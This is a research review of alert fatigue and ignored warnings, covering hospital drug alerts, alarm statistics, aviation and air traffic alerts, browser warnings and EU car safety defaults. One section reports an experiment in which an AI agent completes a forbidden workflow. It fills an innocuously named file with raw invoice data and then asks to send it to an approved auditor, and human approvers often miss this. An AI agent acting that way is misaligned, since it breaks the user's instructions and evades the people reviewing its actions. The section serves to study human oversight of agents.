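One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. Under this definition, a doctor who correctly dismisses 95% of alerts isn't fatigued, but one who used to catch the important alerts and no longer does would be. A related suggestion is to compare types of alert. If doctors override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a likely explanation. If they inappropriately override one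 type more than others, they may be underestimating that particular danger, and explaining it better could help more than cutting the number of alerts.

The proposal improves on raw override rates but is hard to apply. Someone has to judge which responses were appropriate, and reviewers in Boston and Seoul showed how unreliable those judgments can be. The proposal also needs a baseline from before fatigue set in. Leuven has had interaction alerts since 2009, so many of its doctors have never worked there without them. Newton and colleagues (2026) recommend also asking clinicians about their experience of fatigue, which could help where no early records exist.

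Bedside monitors produce far more alarms. Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million in 31 days from 461 intensive care patients (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most were silent, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 heart rhythm alarms the team checked, about 89% were false. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths. The causes included alarm fatigue, but also wrong settings and alarms that staff couldn't hear.

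### Ranking alerts by severity

Hospitals can try to get doctors to accept a larger share of alerts by interrupting them only for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a specialist hospital with three levels of alert.

| Alert level | Alerts | Orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
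| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Across all alert levels, the hospital stopped 33% of the orders that triggered an alert, but the rate ranged from nearly all orders at one level to almost none at another. These differences don't measure the effect of ranking on doctors' judgement, because mandatory alerts covered more serious problems and probably gave doctors less choice. Only 1% of orders that triggered a reminder were stopped, which suggests that moving an alert down to a reminder is close to switching it off. That may be fine for a low-risk problem, but the hospital should make that choice knowingly.

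Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. NEJM Journal Watch reports that intensive care doctors and pharmacists considered only 62% of the potential drug interaction alerts clinically relevant. The units then switched, in random order, to a system that showed only high-risk interactions. After adjustment for differences between patients, they gave 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. The trial counted the drugs patients received, so doctors merely clicking "accept" more often can't explain the drop. But four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so part of the gain may have come from having alerts at all.

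More specific alerts don't always help. In another hospital trial, doctors received highly patient-specific support for drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. They monitored potassium inadequately in 4.7% of the periods studied, compared with 4.1% in the control group.

Some alerts need fixing before anyone ranks them by severity. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to prompt staff to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. It also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record, and that clinician could only dismiss it, whatever its severity.

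### Better prescriptions, but little evidence of healthier patients

Alerts seem to change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of many kinds of prescribing alert, and 58 reported a benefit to prescribing. Benefits were less common in the more rigorous studies, the randomised trials (8 of 13), than in those that compared prescribing over time (50 of 56), where prescribing may have been improving for other reasons.

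Only 11 of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients. Seven found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. One of the others, a trial of an alert that was almost impossible to override, ended early. The alert was meant to stop doctors prescribing the anticoagulant warfarin with a particular antibiotic, but it delayed the antibiotic for some patients who needed it and led to others going without warfarin by mistake. Forcing doctors to comply lowers the override rate but can harm patients when the alert is wrong.

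The evidence that drug interaction alerts benefit patients is thin. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds of the desired change in prescribing, though the estimate was imprecise. The odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts targeted were 14% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Death rates didn't differ significantly either, so the alerts may have a useful benefit for patients or none.

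Any benefit from interaction alerts is hard to detect partly because harm is rare. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* (Baysari, Li and colleagues) compared two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced them without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from before and after the change and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which only 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of harm or of clinically relevant interactions. An earlier study of three Australian hospitals, *Drug drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* (Li and colleagues, 2024), found that 27% of potential interactions were clinically relevant and also put actual harm below 1%. Even with an error-free database, then, a system that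 flagged every potential interaction would produce mostly unnecessary alerts.

Baysari told Australian Pharmacist, in *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, that her team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to go without the alerts, because everyone assumed they worked. She would not recommend turning interaction alerts on without smarter technology to select them. She also objects that when a hospital keeps adding alerts, clinicians become responsible for working out which ones matter and are blamed if they miss one that did.

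## Why do people ignore or disable alerts?

People ignore or disable alerts for at least five reasons: most of the alerts are false, the same alert keeps coming back, the alert gets in the way of what they are trying to do, they have seen the system make a mistake, or they lack the time or knowledge to judge the alert. The first reason has the strongest experimental support. But people who can quickly check an alert rarely ignore it, even when nearly all the alerts are false.

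The causes often occur together, and the term "alert fatigue" doesn't distinguish between them. Ray and colleagues' definition covers "excessive or irrelevant alerts", but having too many alerts and having irrelevant ones are separate problems. A hospital could halve its alerts without making the remaining ones any more relevant.

### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

The predictive value of an alert is the share of alerts that point to a real danger. It depends on how good the detector is and also on how common the danger is. Suppose a detector catches 95% of dangers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, and one case in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 cases, it produces these results:

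| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are real, so the predictive value is about 1.9%. The detector's 5% error rate produces 4,995 false alerts because it applies to 99,900 harmless cases, while the 95% catch rate applies to only 100 dangerous ones. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangers caught and *f* the share of harmless cases flagged, the predictive value is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

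The manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 95% accurate, since it is right in 95% of all cases, but a user who notices only the alerts would find it wrong 98% of the time. The detector is far more reliable when it gives no alert, missing a danger in only about one of every 19,000 such cases.

If one case in ten were dangerous, the same detector would give 9,500 true alerts and 4,500 false ones, for a predictive value of 68%. Engineers who test a detector on a sample with many dangerous cases can therefore get a much better impression of it than its users will.

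### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Most detectors calculate a score, and the designer picks the threshold at which the alert sounds. Designers typically set it low, despite the extra false alarms, because they assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm (Wickens and Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*). Makers of medical equipment do the same, according to *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020).

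The assumption is often reasonable. The detector in the example gives about 53 false alarms for every danger it catches, so it is worth having if a miss is more than 53 times as bad as a false alarm. A mid-air collision is worse than 53 unnecessary glances at a radar screen. Designers may also have a self-interested motive, since people will blame them for an accident the system missed, while users lose a few seconds to each false alarm.

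But the calculation assumes that users respond to every alert. If they respond to one in six and can't tell which are real, they will act on only about 16 of the 95 dangers the detector catches. A stricter detector that caught only 60 dangers would protect them better if they acted on all its alerts. The right threshold therefore depends on how much less often people respond as predictive value falls.

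### How people respond as predictive value falls

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on how people respond to alarms, with 256 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When the alarm went off, they had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

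Five groups of participants used an alarm that caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were correct was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants practised on 100 containers with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the alarm was right and wrong.

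By the second half of the experiment, participants responded on average to about 16% of alarms when 10% were real, and to nearly all when 70% or more were real. Individuals varied widely. Of the 35 participants for whom half the alarms or fewer were real, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

Researchers call the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. In this experiment, ignoring alarms was a sensible way to earn money. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, whether they had missed a fault or reworked a good container. They could not tell true alarms from false ones, so ignoring them all gave the most correct decisions whenever fewer than half were real. Participants in these groups also completed more supply orders. Outside a laboratory, a miss usually does much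 more harm than a false alarm, so ignoring alarms could be rational for someone trying to get through a shift and still be dangerous.

A second experiment let 80 new participants check an alarm against perfectly reliable data before deciding. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their orders. Hardly anyone ignored alarms now. Even when only 10% were real, participants checked almost all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking left less time for orders. Across the three groups with the least reliable alarms, participants completed about 19% fewer orders than the equivalent groups in the first experiment.

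In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants kept checking when alarms were nearly always false, although the researchers had expected them to stop, as they did when alarms were nearly always right. Participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of missing a faulty one, although both errors carried the same penalty. They seem to have brought a dislike of missing dangers from ordinary life. In a third experiment, checking took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 participants ignored most of their alarms.

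These results weaken the claim that false alarms by themselves make people ignore true ones. The effect was much smaller when participants could check whether an alarm was true than when they had to guess. But the sessions were short, and each person saw at most a few hundred containers. Someone who has checked false alarms for five years may be less diligent than a student who has done it for half an hour. Also, even the worst alarm in Berlin was right about five times as often as the one in the worked example.

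An alert's urgency can also affect how people respond to it. Ruskin and colleagues describe a 2001 simulation in which people watched for aircraft on a collision course. Some alerts came 15 seconds before the collision and required only closer monitoring, while others came five seconds before and required action. The alerts' reliability significantly affected response times to the early alerts but hardly affected response times to the late ones. People may be quicker to discount a warning that doesn't require a specific action.

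*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007), the best-known summary of this laboratory work, combined results from 20 studies. It found that people did worse with the automation than without it when reliability was below about 70%. That figure is easy to misapply to alerts, because reliability counts the times a detector correctly stays silent as well as its correct alerts. The detector in the worked example is 95% reliable in this sense, yet fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct.

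### Are false alarms worse than misses?

A miss can also change how people use an alert. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alert sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on when it is silent. In one simple theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who steered a cursor while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no alert, and the others had a perfect alert, an alert that gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, or an alert that missed 32 of 40 failures. False alarms did more harm than misses. The group with false alarms was worse at telling failures from normal readings than the group with no alert, while the group whose alert missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group.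 False alarms also reduced reliance on the alert. Participants steered worse even while it was silent, presumably because they were watching the gauge themselves.

The group with false alarms still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but they also reported a failure after 35% of the false ones. Much of their poor performance therefore came from believing the alert too often rather than ignoring it. Each group had about eight people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

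Wickens and Colcombe ran two experiments with student pilots and reached nearly the opposite recommendation. The pilots kept a simulated aircraft steady while a cockpit display warned them of conflicts, meaning traffic that would come too close. In one experiment, the standard alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts. In the other, an alert with a lower threshold gave 16 false alarms and missed four conflicts. Pilots complied less with the lower-threshold alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better.

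The two studies are easier to reconcile by comparing the share of alerts that were real. Lowering the threshold reduced that share only slightly for the pilots, from 78% to 72%, and led to six fewer misses. In the gauge experiment, 56% of the alerts were real for one group and 100% for the other. A designer can therefore add some false alarms to an alert that is usually right without much harm. Neither experiment supports doing so when only 2% of alerts are real, and dangers were much more common in both experiments than they are at work.

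### Air traffic controllers and the cry-wolf effect

Air traffic control software issues a conflict alert when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that in real operations 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were needless, or "nuisance", alerts, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based the estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures can't also show that needless alerts cause controllers not to respond.

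Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, avoided that problem by using radar tracks to judge separately whether an alert was true and whether the aircraft then changed course. They examined 497 alerts from five American facilities, 47% of them false, and found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts didn't miss more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly, and loss of safe separation was no more common there.

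Air traffic controllers watch the traffic continuously, so they can judge an alert at a glance, much as the Berlin participants could once they had data to check. The FAA report *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but this is weak evidence of neglect. Many of the alerts were very brief, and some needed no response because controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

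The 2009 study is good evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but it compared only five facilities, and about half of their alerts were true. Controllers in West Africa had a much worse system. For *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li had three experienced controllers review all 315 conflict alerts from one region's upper airspace over 11 months of 2023. Only two were valid, a predictive value of 0.6%. In 229 cases, the software mistook one aircraft, tracked by two kinds of sensor, for two aircraft and warned that they were about to collide.

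In a survey of 26 controllers, seven said they inhibited these alarms. The other 19 said they analysed an alarm before acknowledging it, even though more than 99% were false. People tend to overstate their own diligence, however, so fewer may have done this in practice. The controllers who inhibited the alarms blamed their frequency, yet the system produced fewer than one a day. The high share of false alarms was probably a bigger problem than the number of alarms.

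The false alerts led to no accidents or other reportable incidents, and controllers had other, more accurate tools for spotting conflicts early. But whole organisations can stop using alerts too, not just individuals. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, writes that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic providers to deactivate safety systems completely, so controllers who would have kept checking the alerts no longer have that choice.

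### Repetition: browser warnings and phone permissions

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a signal the more it repeats. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can happen even when the signal is always right, just as people stop noticing the ticking of an accurate clock.

Much of the evidence comes from computer security. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues studied the screens that listed what a phone app wanted access to, just before the user installed it. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list, both in a survey of 308 people and in a laboratory study of 25. This is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it, because the study didn't follow people over time as they saw more of these screens. Android apps now request many of these permissions when they first need them.

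*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and challenged the view that people always click through them. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings that a site's encrypted connection might not be secure, and 70% of Chrome's.

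The same kind of warning had very different results in two browsers. Firefox required more clicks to continue and remembered approved sites by default, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings. Chrome users may have been more used to the warnings, or they may just have found it easier to continue. The connection warnings were also often false alarms, caused by badly configured websites rather than attackers. We can't distinguish between these explanations using browser logs alone.

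In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues tested a redesigned Chrome warning that made the safe choice the prominent one. They reported that it led nearly 30% more users to turn back but did little to improve their understanding of the threat. A warning can therefore change what people do without making them think about it, which is useful if the browser is right but less useful if the decision needs human judgement.

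The clearest evidence of habituation comes from Vance and colleagues' *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). They scanned participants' brains and tracked their eye movements as they repeatedly viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight, but it fell more slowly when the warnings changed in appearance. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings on their phones less and less, and varying the warnings' appearance again reduced the decline.

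These experiments are stronger evidence than click-through rates because the researchers repeated the warnings under controlled conditions. They also suggest that varying the warnings helps, though probably only temporarily. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the variation too.

People can also carry the habit over to a dialog they have never seen. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) tested different consent dialogs on more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. People may therefore respond to a new approval prompt with habits they formed over years of seeing other prompts.

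Good intentions can lead to repetitive alerts, as happened in aircraft cockpits. Ruskin and colleagues report that the number of possible alerts more than doubled, from about 188 on the Boeing 707 to about 455 on the later 747, after investigators of a series of accidents concluded that most of the accidents were avoidable. Each new alert may have had a good justification.

### When an alert gets in the way

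Some nuisance alerts are correct. When burnt toast sets off a smoke detector, the cook already knows the cause and wants the noise to stop. Ruskin and colleagues give a similar example from air traffic control. Software may warn that two aircraft are converging when the controller already knows that one will soon turn away. The controller then has to deal with the alert as well as the traffic.

Audible alerts are particularly hard to ignore while working. Ruskin and colleagues describe studies from the 1970s onwards in which pilots turned off audible alerts that designers had added to reduce how much pilots had to monitor visually. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, people doing a visual search task also disabled sound signals, apparently to reduce their workload. These findings are consistent with the drivers' reports that they switched off safety features because the alerts were annoying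 or distracting.

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. According to Ruskin and colleagues, someone had inhibited its combustible gas alarm a year earlier so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew at night, and this contributed to the disaster. The alarm would rarely have disturbed the crew's sleep if it had sounded only for gas.

The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence on predictive value. It consists mostly of people's stated reasons and cases with several causes. The first Berlin experiment comes closest to a direct test, because ignoring alarms left participants more time for paid work, but the researchers varied the alarm's predictive value and kept the pay the same. A better test would keep the alarms the same and vary what people lose by stopping to deal with them.

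### Losing trust after seeing a mistake

A person who learns that 90% of alarms are false can reasonably respond to them less often. Loss of trust is a separate cause of ignored alerts only if people react to an error more strongly than the system's record justifies.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. In five experiments, participants chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own. One task was to predict business students' performance from their applications. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

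Later work narrowed the claim. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, so both results can be true. People may start out trusting an algorithm and then judge it harshly when it fails. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

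In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. They also earned more, because the model's forecasts were better than their own. This suggests that some of the resistance comes from having no control over the model's errors.

These experiments involved forecasts, which people could take their time to consider. An alert usually interrupts other work, and its user may see hundreds of errors rather than a handful, so the results may not carry over directly. Research on gauges and alarms shows a related overreaction. Ruskin and colleagues describe experiments in which one faulty aid made people trust the other aids less, even after the researchers told them the aids were unconnected. The loss of trust was less widespread with eight aids than with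 four. One notoriously bad alert at a hospital or software company may therefore make people trust the good ones less.

### Too little time or knowledge

Being able to check alerts helps people less when they are busy. In the fourth Berlin experiment, Manzey and colleagues raised participants' workload with an extra task, and this weakened the benefit of being able to check alarms. Making each check longer had not weakened it, so people apparently cope better with slow checks when they have one other job than when they have two.

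Several alerts at once cause a similar problem, even when each would be helpful on its own. In flight simulator research that Ruskin and colleagues review, pilots reacted more slowly to traffic warnings when they faced more than one possible conflict. In a nuclear plant, a single fault can set off so many alarms that they exhaust operators' attention just as they need to find the source.

People may also not understand the alerts they read. In the 2012 Android study, only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Most of the others could have read every screen carefully and still made a poor decision.

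An experiment with AI agents separates lack of information from inattention better than the phone study did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient was approved and the filename looked ordinary, but the agent had filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

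Each volunteer used one of four prompts and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
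| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

These volunteers each made only 12 decisions, and half involved violations, so they had little reason to assume that every request was safe. They still approved more than half of the unsafe actions when the prompt gave only a short description. Approvals fell as the prompts showed more, so much of that failure was due to missing information. It is less clear whether organising the facts better also helped. After statistical adjustment, the estimated improvement between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Only 20 people saw each prompt, and Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

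The better prompts took at least twice as long as the simplest one and felt more demanding. At these speeds, 100 requests would take about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 64 minutes with the full log. Giving people enough information to judge each request can therefore leave them too little time to do so, unless they receive fewer requests.

### What a better detector would fix

Better detection is the most helpful remedy for low predictive value, but only if it greatly reduces false alarms. If the detector in the worked example caught every danger instead of 95%, its predictive value would still be only about 2%. To make half of its alerts real, engineers would have to cut the share of harmless cases it flags from 5% to about 0.1%.

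That improvement would also help with repetition and lack of time, because the number of alerts would fall from 5,090 to about 190. At eight seconds per check, as in Berlin, a person could check them all in 25 minutes instead of more than 11 hours. It would do little about repetition when the alerts are already correct, as many lane warnings are.

Trust would recover only partly if errors became rare. In the algorithm aversion experiments, people turned away from a model that outperformed them, so even rare errors can put users off. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people made poor use of even a highly sensitive aid that displayed how certain it was. They gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from working together. Letting users adjust the automation, or showing them its record alongside their own, might help more than another small gain in accuracy.

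Lack of knowledge matters less as predictive value rises. If 95% of alerts are real, someone can follow them without understanding why and usually be right, as the Berlin participants were when they responded to reliable alarms without checking. If half are real, the person needs evidence they can check to work out which ones, and a more accurate detector doesn't provide that by itself.

Whether an alarm conflicts with the user's goals depends on what it detects. A better gas sensor could have let the Deepwater Horizon crew sleep with the alarm on. But making toast can produce real smoke, so a better smoke sensor wouldn't help there. The cook would need a device that could recognise a fire.

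## How much do default settings decide?

A default is the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. It can keep a feature on for most people if they find the feature tolerable, but otherwise it mainly affects how much effort they need to turn it off. Carmakers and regulators can therefore use defaults to reduce disuse without building a better detector, but probably by less than the research on defaults suggests.

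### Four ways to set a feature

| Arrangement | Example | What it takes to go without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Off until chosen | Super Cruise in General Motors cars | Nothing |
| On until changed | Lane systems that keep their last setting | One change, which lasts |
| On again at every start | Speed assistance in new EU cars | A change on every trip |
| Impossible to switch off | Event data recorders in new EU cars | Tampering, or buying another car |

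The default setting affects what we can infer from a count of active systems. If a feature is off by default, drivers who use it have chosen it. If it is on by default and keeps its last setting, we know only that drivers who leave it on haven't disliked it enough to turn it off once. If it turns back on every time the car starts, we can infer almost nothing from the count.

AI agents have defaults too, such as auto mode in Claude Code.

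### Why people keep the setting they are given

Changing a setting requires effort, even if it takes only a minute. People may also treat the default as advice, assuming the maker had a reason for it. Many others never notice they had a choice.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). An effect of that size would raise uptake from half of people when they have to opt in to about three-quarters when they have to opt out.

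That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and the results of individual studies varied far more. Most found that defaults worked, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

An older experiment suggests one reason for the variation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. The opt-out default worked so well mainly because most people were willing to donate anyway.

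Much of this research concerns decisions that people make once and then rarely think about, such as whether to be a registered donor. A lane warning sounds often, and every alert reminds drivers that they can turn it off, so they won't keep it on for long just because they've forgotten about it. A few wrong alerts may also convince them that the factory setting was a bad recommendation, which leaves the effort of changing it as the main reason to keep it.

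That would explain why most drivers of the Hondas that IIHS inspected in 2015 had turned off the lane warning but left the collision warning on, even though both systems kept their last setting.

### The European always-on rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have three safety systems that are active whenever the driver starts the car, so drivers who don't want them must switch them off again each time. The systems are intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers who exceed the limit or holds the car back, automatic emergency braking, and emergency lane keeping, which steers only when the car is about to leave its lane dangerously.

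Drivers can still override these systems or switch them off for the trip. Emergency braking and lane keeping can only be switched off one at a time, each through a sequence of actions. The event data recorder, which stores information about a crash, has no off switch. The speed assistance requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026), to nearly all new cars since July 2024. In July 2026 the EU added a warning for distracted drivers (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026).

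If it takes five seconds to switch speed assistance off, a driver who makes three trips a day would spend about an hour and a half a year doing so. That may deter someone who finds the system mildly irritating, but it is unlikely to deter someone who hears false warnings on every journey. The rule probably helps most with drivers who switch a system off for one awkward road and would otherwise forget to switch it back on.

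The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the detailed rules for speed assistance, gives carmakers considerable freedom. They can warn with sound or vibration, make the accelerator pedal push back, or have the car limit its own speed. They may let drivers mute one warning, or silence the sound for a whole trip and keep a visual warning. They may also have the system switch back on only if the driver's door has been opened, so restarting the engine after a short stop need not bring the beeping back.

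Richard Schram is the technical director of Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Europe. According to Passingham, in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, Schram stressed that Euro NCAP does not require the beeping and hoped that "the unacceptable audible warnings" would go. Passingham blames the Commission for the warnings, which is only partly fair because the rules require some form of feedback but let carmakers choose a silent one.

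Passingham also describes a problem with ordinary lane keeping, which guides a car back towards the middle of its lane when there is no emergency. It isn't mandatory, but Euro NCAP took points from cars that lacked it or didn't turn it on by default, so most new cars in Britain start with it on. In many of them, drivers can't turn it off without also losing the emergency function, so a driver who only wants to stop the tugging at the wheel gives up the part that might prevent a crash.

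The Commission also arranged to collect data on actual use, which is better evidence than a survey. Carmakers must report how much of the time or distance people drive with speed assistance on and off, separately for sound, vibration, pedal feedback and speed control. Approval authorities had to send the combined figures to the Commission from July 2024, and at least every six months for two years after that. The data could show how much driving is done with the default left on, and whether drivers keep pedal feedback on more than warning sounds.

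### Is it 46% of British drivers, or 11%?

Two British surveys from early 2025 appear to conflict on how many drivers turn off speed assistance, with figures that differ by a factor of four. The consumer organisation Which? surveyed about 1,560 car owners in January. Its *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports that, among owners with each feature, 46% turned off speed assistance at least some of the time, 42% lane keeping and 34% emergency braking. The road safety charity Brake surveyed 2,016 drivers in March, and its *Vehicle safety technology* gives 11% for speed assistance, 10% for lane keeping and 6% for emergency braking.

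The 46% includes drivers who turn speed assistance off only occasionally. But as with the two Australian surveys, much of the gap exists because the percentages describe different groups. Which? counted only drivers whose cars had the feature. In Brake's full results, 167 of about 1,530 people (10.9%) had switched speed assistance off. But only 34.8% of drivers, or roughly 700 people, said their car had it, so many of the 1,530 must have had nothing to switch off. Dividing 167 by 700 gives about 24%.

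The wording of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference between 24% and 46%. Brake asked, "Have you switched off any of these safety features?" Drivers may have thought this meant a lasting setting, and answered no if the system had come back on that morning. They may also find it easier to admit to switching a feature off "some of the time" than to answer a plain yes. Taken literally, though, Brake's question should produce the higher figure, because anyone who turns a feature off some of the time has switched it off at least once.

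Some respondents were wrong about what they had switched off. Brake notes that 8% said they had switched off the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights when the driver brakes hard, and 2% the event data recorder, though neither can be switched off. Errors of that size matter when the figure for speed assistance is only 11%. Brake's headline figure, that 35% had switched off at least one feature, also seems to include the 4.5% who weren't sure.

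Neither survey shows how well the always-on rule works. Great Britain had not adopted the EU requirements at the time, although most cars sold there use software designed for both markets. Only 16% of Brake's respondents had a car less than two years old. Many of the others may have had systems that stayed off once switched off.

Turning a feature back on every morning doesn't address drivers' reasons for switching it off, which also suggests that the default has limits. Most of those who disabled speed assistance told Which? that they didn't need it. In Brake's survey, 60% of drivers who had switched off lane keeping found it annoying.

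### What car safety ratings began to measure in 2026

A system that makes mistakes is worse for drivers if they can't switch it off for good, because the mistakes return with every trip. Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, tested how well several models recognised speed limits. Doyle (2026), in *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*, reports that the worst car showed the wrong limit at about one in four of the places where the limit changed, and the best at about one in ten. Some displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 100 mph. Passingham mentions cars that mistook a three-tonne weight limit for a speed limit of 30.

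Official tests measure accuracy over the distance driven, which can hide these errors. Suppose the limit changes ten times on a 20-kilometre trip, and the car has the wrong limit for 200 metres after one of the changes. It is right for 99% of the distance but at only 90% of the changes. Drivers are more likely to notice errors at the changes, because that is when they are looking for a new limit.

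Euro NCAP used to check speed assistance on a route of about 100 kilometres. Since 2026, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, its testers have driven each model more than 2,000 kilometres through at least three countries. They use cameras, radar and laser sensors to establish the true speed limit, and log how the car responds. Overestimating the limit can be dangerous, while underestimating it produces false alarms.

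Euro NCAP describes the on-road tests as a response to complaints about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. But better recognition of speed limits won't help when drivers find correct warnings annoying.

Tests of the more intrusive features are coming later in Europe. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes a trial car with three cameras and an accelerometer, which researchers used to compare the force of a steering correction with how it felt to the driver. CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real-world testing* reports that on-road testing will extend to other assistance systems in 2029. Euro NCAP also plans to start penalising cars that year for beeping too much, according to Baut's *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* (2026).

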